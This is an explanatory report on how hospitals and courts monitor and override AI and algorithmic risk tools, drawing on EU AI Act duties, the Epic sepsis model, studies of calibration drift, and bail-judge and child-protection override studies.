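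### Who may act

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. Making people responsible for oversight without giving them that power creates an illusion of control.

The hospital could let any doctor or nurse move a letter and report a pattern, and let the doctor on duty for the AI restrict or suspend it without asking anyone. Restarting it could require two people, including one who has checked the repair. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because a premature restart puts patients at risk, while an unnecessary stop mostly takes up staff time with reading. But the duty doctor can't use this power in practice unless the hospital has planned who will read 1,000 letters a week in the AI's place.

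The EU's AI Act splits the duties for high-risk systems between the provider (here the vendor) and the deployer (here the hospital). Laux and Ruschemeier explain that Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, and to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. For medical AI, this means that clinicians need ways to question, override or suspend AI-supported decisions, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026).

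The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online text of that part of the Act, lists what deployers must do:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to its instructions
- keep the logs they control for at least six months
- suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk, and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities
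- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs for anyone who may have to reopen old cases. If the doctors find a fault when they check patients' outcomes after a year, the older logs could already be gone.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze performance data, including data from deployers, throughout a system's lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155* lists timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring.

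Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, including Articles 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as assessing emergency calls | December 2, 2027 |
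| Regulated products, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use before the relevant date above | August 2, 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

Other systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The 2028 date would probably apply to the hospital's AI if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

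The amendment didn't postpone Article 72, but it did postpone the rules defining the high-risk systems and requirements that the article refers to, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet. The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Until the postponed rules apply, a hospital that wants these protections should put them in its own rules and its contract with the vendor.

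### How this step fails

Everyone may assume that someone else is acting. The public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which reported in 2001, found that nobody was monitoring the quality of care. A national advisory group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, while the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was. Bristol was not unusual. *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality* reports that investigations of major failures in several countries found problems that people had often known about for a long time but had not addressed.

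The AI Act could create a similar gap. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, although working conditions that the deployer controls also contribute to the bias. The hospital can reduce the risk by naming one person to answer each alarm and setting a deadline.

People can also find a reason to dismiss every warning. Stafford Hospital in England had a high death rate in the 2000s, and its managers put much of their effort into checking whether poor record-keeping was to blame. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that mortality alerts were critical in triggering an investigation, which found severe failings in emergency care.

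Such explanations are tempting because they are often right. Family doctors raised concerns about the death rate at Harold Shipman's practice, but the police didn't take them seriously enough, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. Shipman murdered an estimated 250 patients. A later analysis found 11 other family doctors with death rates similar to Shipman's, and Mohammed and Stevens report that the number of their patients dying in nursing homes adequately explained the excess.

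A correct explanation for one figure does not rule out problems that the figure does not measure. After its 2010 alarm, Shrewsbury and Telford reviewed its own patient records and found no significant concerns about care. In 2022, an independent review led by the midwife Donna Ockenden found serious failings in the trust's maternity care over about two decades. The change in record-keeping may still explain the mortality ratio, which was a poor way to detect harm to mothers and babies. Doctors who accept an innocent explanation should write down how much of the change in the figure it accounts for and when they will check again.

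Hospitals can also meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. In New York, Marshall and Mohammed found 12 unusual changes in hospitals' mix of bypass patients, 11 of them toward patients with a lower risk of dying. The number of operations also fell by 20% over the decade. They see some evidence that hospitals were choosing safer patients, but the trend is hard to interpret because the state recalculated its risk model every year. A hospital that turns away risky patients can lower its death rate without improving its surgery. The referral hospital could likewise lower its miss rate by returning unclear letters to family doctors before the AI sorts them, so the dashboard should count returned letters too.

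Vendors can make an investigation impossible by withholding information. Houston's school district used a private company's software to rate teachers, and the company kept its formulas secret even from the district. The district also said it wouldn't promptly correct a single wrong score, because doing so would require rerunning the analysis for everyone. The teachers claimed they had no fair way to challenge their scores, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed that claim to go to trial.

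A model can also change in ways that its users don't expect. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Khan and Saeed describe a hypothetical medical case in which a supplier retrains the model underlying a triage system. They recommend returning to the last validated version while the provider tests the new one, and including a contract clause that requires notice of such changes. They also warn that a company building on someone else's model may be unable to make the supplier hand over its documentation unless the contract requires it.

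The hospital can also check for changes to the model that the vendor hasn't announced by submitting the same 200 reference letters itself every week. It first needs to know how much the AI's answers normally vary from run to run. An unusual number of changed answers would then suggest that someone has altered the model.

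## Evidence from hospitals

Many US hospitals report that they monitor their AI, but few have published what they check or what they found. The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, which a hospital's chief information officer usually fills in. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on this survey, that 58.1% of hospitals with machine learning models in 2024 evaluated and monitored them after introducing them.

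*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown of the answers from hospitals that use predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or score them for risks such as readmission.

| Predictive models monitored after introduction | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| All or most | 58% |
| Some or few | 20% |
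| None | About 3% |
| Respondent didn't know | 18% |

Fifty-eight percent of hospitals monitor all or most of their models, and 79% monitor at least some (the shares don't add up exactly because of rounding). Hardly any respondents said that their hospital monitored none, but almost one in five didn't know. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 58.1% and adds that most of these hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, a finding that Huang and colleagues don't report.

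In the survey reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents stated what proportion of their predictive AI had been monitored with local data, but their answers can't show how good the monitoring was. A hospital that looks at one accuracy figure a year could give the same answer as one whose doctors grade a random sample every week. Only about half of hospitals responded, and those with weak monitoring may have been less willing to respond.

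Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Several groups can catch more problems than one group can, but each can also assume that another is watching, as happened at Bristol. Huang and colleagues found that 16.8% of hospitals with such models weren't sure in 2024 who had developed them, up from 1.0% a year earlier. A hospital that doesn't know who made a model will have trouble getting it fixed.

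Hospitals also have a growing amount of AI to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one of 16 listed uses had nine on average. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The 2024 questions about monitoring covered only predictive AI.

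Official advice to monitor health AI is much more common than published evidence of monitoring in practice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 frameworks for governing health AI called for maintenance and monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring but offered few agreed methods or thresholds for action, and little evidence from systems in routine use.

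Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies in which nearly all projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued oversight by clinicians. Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was entirely absent is too strong, because research articles often end at launch. Some of these hospitals may have monitored their AI without describing it, though other hospitals would then be unable to learn from their programs.

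### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it on 38,455 hospital stays.

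According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model's AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. The results at the alert threshold that the Michigan researchers examined were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
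|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

Bedside staff were poorly placed to discover this. A nurse who responds to alerts finds sepsis in about one patient in eight, which may seem reasonable for a warning system. When a patient without an alert develops sepsis, staff treat it, and nothing prompts them to record that the alert never came. To find the 1,709 missed cases, someone had to list every patient with sepsis, flagged or not, and then look up the model's scores.

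Even the correct alerts were less useful than they looked. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it could issue an alert for a patient whose doctor already suspected an infection. A clinician would remember such an alert as correct. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

Staff did notice a different fault. In April 2020, the first wave of COVID-19 patients set off so many false alerts at the University of Michigan's hospital that its clinical AI committee withdrew the model, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. A flood of false alerts is easier to notice than a missing alert because it interrupts people's work.

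Epic revised the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company had changed the inputs and the definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training can reduce errors caused by differences between hospitals, but it doesn't prevent a model from becoming less accurate later.

### Early signs of decline

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large medical center in St. Petersburg, Russia, for 18 to 24 months. The center used them to predict deterioration in ward patients, warn of sepsis, support diagnosis in outpatient clinics and estimate risks based on CT and MRI scans. The developers had tested all four before the center introduced them, and nobody changed the models, inputs or thresholds during the study.

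Kopanitsa compared those test results with results from the first six months of use and from the period after that. The measures included AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks differ between patients as much as the real risks do. A slope below 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients.

| System | AUROC: test, first six months, later | Calibration slope: test, first six months, later | Time until the true outcome was known |
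|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the first three systems, AUROC hardly changed during the first six months, while the slope fell by about a tenth. A team that watched only AUROC would have thought the models were fine. Kopanitsa found that in the first three months alone, the slope fell by an average of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.11) and AUROC by 0.01 (0 to 0.02). The predicted risks also became too high on average, which, with a fixed threshold, puts too many patients on the list for urgent attention.

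The system for scans is a partial exception, because its AUROC fell noticeably in the first six months and ended up 0.07 lower, the largest drop of the four. The two measures also use different scales, so a fall of 0.08 in one isn't necessarily more serious than a fall of 0.01 in the other. Still, calibration was the earlier warning in most of these systems, and a hospital that already records predicted risks and outcomes can calculate it with little extra work.

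Computers can measure some signals immediately, without waiting for outcomes, such as how many of a model's expected inputs are missing and how late the data arrive. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results that weren't ready and unfinished documentation. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse in months with more missing inputs. Changes in patients' demographics had little connection with calibration.

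Missing and late data increased either before calibration worsened or at the same time, so they didn't always give an early warning. Two measures that both change steadily over 18 months will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusted for time, but the study can't establish that missing data caused the decline. It also covers only four systems at one center and excluded any that staff had retrained or adjusted, so it can't show how often hospitals notice a decline and repair it.

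Even so, the referral hospital could easily add such counts to its dashboard. Suppose 5% of letters normally arrive without the blood results that the AI uses, but the share jumps to 20% when a laboratory changes its file format. The doctors could learn of this the next day. If the missing results doubled the miss rate, the doctors would need about 14 weeks on average to detect the increase from 81 graded letters a week, even with a cumulative sum chart.

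### What programs have found and changed

A hospital can start monitoring an AI system before anyone relies on it. Conor Corbin and colleagues at Stanford described a platform for this, DEPLOYR, in 2023. They ran a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, in which the software recorded each prediction but didn't show it to clinicians. The models' performance on current patients differed from the estimates based on old records. Conteh and colleagues report that DEPLOYR tracks AUROC, calibration and changes in the data. Predictions in a silent trial can't distort the outcomes by influencing treatment, but the trial can't show whether doctors would later trust the model too much.

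Continued checks can also reveal that a system was poor from the start. Conteh and colleagues describe an AI that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its AUROC was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use in several hospitals, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. A control chart based on those weeks might have shown nothing unusual, because the AUROC was low throughout.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff at a National Health Service trust in England studied cases where clinicians disagreed with an AI that detects fractures. The staff also ran short cycles of trying a change and checking the result. They collected recurring problems in areas such as safety, staffing, procurement and monitoring. A group including clinicians, nurses, data scientists and the AI's developers then turned these problems into a checklist for introducing other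 AI systems.

The trust has since used the checklist in other projects, including one on chest conditions, but the checklist's developers don't count this as independent validation. Studying disagreements also leaves out fractures that both the clinician and the AI missed. A hospital could look for these in a random sample of the scans on which the two agreed.

AI-written notes need a different kind of review because they can be wrong in many ways. In 2024 Aaron Tierney and colleagues reported that 3,442 physicians at The Permanente Medical Group in California had used a newly introduced AI note-taking tool in 303,266 consultations over ten weeks. Reviewers compared 35 notes with transcripts and scored them an average of 48 out of 50 for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness.

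The individual mistakes were more informative than the average. In one case, a physician mentioned problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the AI recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease. In another, the physician talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the AI recorded it as done. A busy physician could overlook either error, because the notes read well and use the right words.

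A sample of 35 notes is too small to find most such errors. A kind of mistake that appears in 2% of notes has a 49% chance of being missing from all 35, yet it would occur about 6,000 times across 303,266 consultations. Hospitals could grade a larger random sample and separately search for notes that mention examinations, which are especially easy to check against the recording.

Outside researchers provided the clearest example of a check across many patients leading to the repair of an algorithm. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm used future healthcare costs to measure need, but hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a result, it gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified.

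A doctor couldn't have detected this from a single score, because they couldn't know what score an equally ill white patient had received. The researchers compared thousands of Black and white patients with the same scores and found that the Black patients had more chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias. Obermeyer's team then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as costs. In tests on the developer's national data, this version reduced the bias by 84%.

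### Comparing the same AI across hospitals

A single hospital often can't tell whether a fault comes from the AI or from its own scanners, patients or staff. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, meant to help. Radiology departments send it the AI's results, with information from the radiologists' reports and details about the scan. The departments can then see how often the AI and the radiologists agree, and how this compares with other sites. If agreement falls only at hospitals with a certain scanner, it makes sense to check the scanner first.

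Agreement has the same weakness as overrides, because it depends on how attentive people are. A registry can reduce this problem by including some cases that radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, or by following patients until biopsies or later scans show whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

The FDA now wants a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use and has given a contract for this to ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety. The contract became public in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help design the evaluation, which should track devices over time where clinicians use them. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals.

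ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices, and has received the first ones. Such reports can quickly alert other hospitals to a serious fault. But they depend on someone noticing the fault, and they don't show how many times the device worked properly. Ten reports would be alarming for a device used 1,000 times a year, but might not be for one used a million times. Schabacker also advised hospitals to check whether their human reviewers catch serious errors, and to decide before buying a device who can take it out of service.

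### Mammography audits

Radiologists who read mammograms have received figures on their own performance for decades. Under US rules based on a 1992 law, a designated physician at each facility must review the outcomes at least once a year and give the radiologists their individual results and those of the facility. Three figures matter most:

- the recall rate, which is the share of screened women whom the radiologist calls back for more tests
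- the cancer detection rate, usually per 1,000 women screened
- the positive predictive value, which is the share of women with a positive result who turn out to have cancer.

The figures have to be read together because a radiologist can find more cancers by calling back almost everyone, or achieve a high positive predictive value by calling back only the most obvious cases. The referral hospital's two tolerances also have to be read together.

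Mammography also has an advantage over many uses of AI, because a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer. But it too has the problem of selective labels. A cancer the radiologist misses may be found only a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital. US rules require facilities to follow up positive mammograms but not to look for cancers among all the women with negative ones.

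Feedback hasn't brought all radiologists within the recommended limits. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2017) studied nearly 1.7 million digital screening mammograms in the United States. Radiologists recalled 11.6% of the women on average and found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings. Most detected cancer at above the recommended minimum rate, but almost half recalled more women than the recommended maximum of 12%. They may have accepted the extra recalls because a missed cancer can lead to a patient's death and a lawsuit.

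Chance also limits what an individual audit can show. US radiologists must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to keep their qualification. At the average detection rate, someone who reads exactly that many will find about five cancers, but chance alone could easily make that two or eight. The recall rate is much more reliable because it would be based on about 111 recalled women.

An AI that reads 50,000 mammograms for a region should find about 255 cancers, and chance variation would usually leave the count between about 224 and 286. Its detection rate is therefore much easier to measure than a single radiologist's. Accurate measurement also matters more, because a fault in the AI could affect every woman screened in the region. If health services audited the AI as they audit radiologists, they could publish its recall and detection rates every quarter and later check which of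 the women it had cleared developed cancer.

### Have patients benefited?

None of these studies compared patients at hospitals that monitored their AI with patients at similar hospitals that didn't. The Michigan researchers found that Epic's sepsis model missed most cases, and Epic later changed it, but that doesn't show that fewer people died of sepsis. Obermeyer's team reduced bias in an algorithm's predictions, but patients would benefit only if hospitals adopted the new version and the extra help worked. The main result reported at the English trust was a checklist.

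Researchers have seldom measured whether the AI itself benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for all AI devices the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found that eight of 50 studies assessed effects on patients, and some of those measured only length of hospital stay or diagnostic accuracy.

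Good results for an AI system also don't show that monitoring works. Conteh and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a sepsis algorithm in which 9.0% of patients died in hospital with the algorithm, compared with 21.3% without it. The trial supports using that algorithm on those patients, but it didn't test whether monitoring the algorithm afterwards would keep deaths low. Conteh and colleagues also describe a study of hospitals from 2022 to 2025, in which trends at hospitals with AI were better for pneumonia deaths but worse for readmissions and sepsis treatment. Hospitals that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so these trends could have other causes.

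Some indirect evidence supports monitoring. The Cochrane review found that feedback modestly improves doctors' own practice, and feedback on an AI could lead to similar improvements. However, the trial of chart training did not show that the sessions increased hospitals' use of control charts or helped patients.

Hospitals that use the same referral AI could test monthly grading directly by starting it at different times, in random order, and recording how long urgent patients wait for a specialist. Suppose the AI's miss rate rises from 1% to 2%, and a hospital detects this after 14 weeks instead of 43. At nine extra missed letters a week, about 260 fewer urgent letters would go to the routine pile. How much this helps would depend on how many of those patients get worse while they wait, which the hospitals would also have to measure.

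## Evidence from courts and child protection

In many parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receive a computed score of the defendant's risk. Most of these scores come from simple point systems, not modern AI, but the judge is in much the same position as a hospital nurse who can accept the AI's label for a letter or move the letter to the other pile. Courts are good places to study such choices because they record every decision, and some assign cases to judges almost at random.

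### How a risk score reaches a judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives the most detailed account, from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. Before each bail hearing, the judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores are based on facts such as age and previous convictions. The report recommends detention if the arrest score is 6. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with regular check-ins. It also lists facts that the algorithm ignores, such as the defendant's address and the details of the charge.

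Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attends. If a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the new case, so the first judge may never learn of it. When a defendant is detained, no one can observe what they would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that only lenient decisions can turn into visible mistakes, which may push judges to be harsher than they should be.

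Other people can change the score before the judge sees it. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in the pretrial process and visits to eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, defendants get a better score if they work at least 20 hours a week, and one officer counted any work that filled the time, whether or not the person paid tax on it. Officers also suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid having to arrange them. Without an interview there is no score, and judges may hold that against the defendant. Many of these changes leave no record, so a court that counts only its judges' overrides will miss them.

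### Judges who overrode the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge can override the algorithm for two reasons. The judge may want to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or may disagree about which people are risky. To measure only the second, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

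difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested before the case ends, and the rate covers only people who were released. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

The algorithm's rate is hard to find because it would have released some people whom the judges detained. The researchers estimated it as follows.

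1. They took all defendants with risk scores up to a certain cutoff.
2. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Judges who work the same shifts get similar defendants, so the results are comparable.
3. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates how much misconduct there would be if judges released the whole group. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't have to extend far.
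4. They repeated this for other cutoffs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm would release. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16% would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse.

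An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. But releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been released.

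The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they should not have been pursuing any other aim. The result was almost the same (91%) when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by the harm it does. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for fairness. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer too, with smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

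### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The two groups had similar experience and politics, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, and no other background clearly mattered.

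Both groups also used the facts that the algorithm used in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used other facts. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They also relied more on money bail, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug treatment. In a survey answered by 28 judges, low-skill judges put more weight on race, and high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

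Low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which a defendant out on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed.

A court might therefore want to let only its best judges override the algorithm. Skill did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases, but the researchers warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individuals reliably. The average judge released about 500 people in 41 months. In a group that size, chance alone can move a misconduct rate of 16% up or down by three points, more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm.

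### Do scores change what judges do?

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk tools in two states did little to reduce incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them.

The most direct test is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated a risk score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The first year's data cover 1,891 cases.

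| | No score (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise to return | 75% | 74% |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 14% | 14% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11% | 12% |
| Later missed a court date | 29% | 30% |
| Later committed a new offense | 28% | 27% |

The score made almost no difference overall, although a trial of this size could miss a change of three or four percentage points in the share of defendants released on a promise. There were signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Imai and colleagues also found that the algorithm's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is much more harmful than unnecessary detention.

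*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, finds that decisions often departed from the recommendations whether or not the judge saw them. It also finds that the recommendations alone were generally less accurate than the judge, the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city. The two studies define accuracy differently and involve different algorithms and judges, so a court can't infer from either result whether its own judges should override its own algorithm, and has to measure this for itself.

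A recommendation can affect judges' decisions more than a risk score does. Judges in Kentucky already knew whether each defendant was at low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Just before the law, judges had released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these cases with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, and found that the law raised this share by 10 to 15 percentage points. Among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, lenient decisions rose by about 50%, although another version of the abstract gives 30% to 40%.

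The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk, so better information can't explain the change. Albright thinks the recommendation protected them from part of the blame for a bad outcome, which would now fall on the legislature.

Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Such a gap can grow across a state even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, and no judge could see it from their own cases.

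People override some algorithmic recommendations because they have a different goal from the one the algorithm was designed to serve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines felony sentencing in Virginia. After judges began to receive risk scores, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts traditionally consider less to blame. If judges had followed the algorithm completely, the biggest change would have been more imprisonment of people under 23.

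Someone who judged these overrides only by reoffending would count leniency toward young people as a mistake. Before calculating anyone's error rate, a court should therefore state in its intended pattern how much weight youth should carry.

### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

People did better at catching an algorithm's errors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has scored the family's risk from 1 to 20 to help workers decide. For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

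In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores shown to the workers with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The most likely explanation is that the workers had other evidence. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a score based on faulty inputs might contradict what they had just read. The bail judges had little beyond the report that contained the score. Call workers could also consult supervisors, while the judges decided alone.

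The studies also tested different skills. The call workers noticed when a faulty program produced bad scores, whereas most of the bail judges failed to improve on a program that was working normally. A nurse could easily do both, noticing at once that the AI has marked a letter about a stroke as routine but making the sorting worse by changing its reasonable decisions.

Reviewing individual decisions well still doesn't fix the software. Each worker who ignored a wrong score may have protected one family, but the next family could still get a wrong score. Recalculating many scores, as the researchers did, can reveal the fault. The county could do this routinely, much as the hospital's doctors resubmitted old letters to check whether their AI had changed.

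The workers' overrides may also have made decisions fairer. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. By contrast, Riley cites studies of bail decisions in which judges' overrides more often favored white defendants.

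### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

If people can correct an algorithm when they have evidence against it, a warning that it is biased might help too. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, none of whom were judges or parole officers.

The participants decided whether to grant parole to imaginary prisoners. The researchers took criminal histories from a Florida dataset and assigned each one to a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, so that no group had a worse record than another. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

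With the charts, participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But adding the charts to the recommendations made only a marginal difference to fairness. The recommendations were balanced between groups, which may explain much of the improvement.

The charts didn't describe a real model either, because the researchers generated the bias figures randomly. The experiment suggests that a reminder about bias can briefly influence laypeople. It doesn't show whether judges would respond to accurate figures about a real system, or keep paying attention after seeing many charts.

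### Showing judges their own figures

Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges may benefit from regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, to learn which facts matter. But feedback only about misconduct could backfire, because low-skill judges already overreact to shocking cases. Judges would also need to see defendants with similar histories who came back to court and stayed out of trouble.

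The economist Will Dobbie and the legal scholar Crystal Yang have planned larger feedback programs. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register randomized trials, describes one version that would show each judge what share of white and non-white defendants they had released, and how many of those had returned to court without a new arrest. The judge could compare these figures with their own past record, the best quarter of local judges, and an estimate of what was achievable.

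In *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, Dobbie and Yang (2020) registered a trial with about 50 Texas judges that combined private feedback with public report cards. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, the team planned to email the judges every month or two and track whether they opened the material. In *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, Dobbie and Yang (2022) registered a trial of private feedback with about 180 judges. Neither registration includes results.

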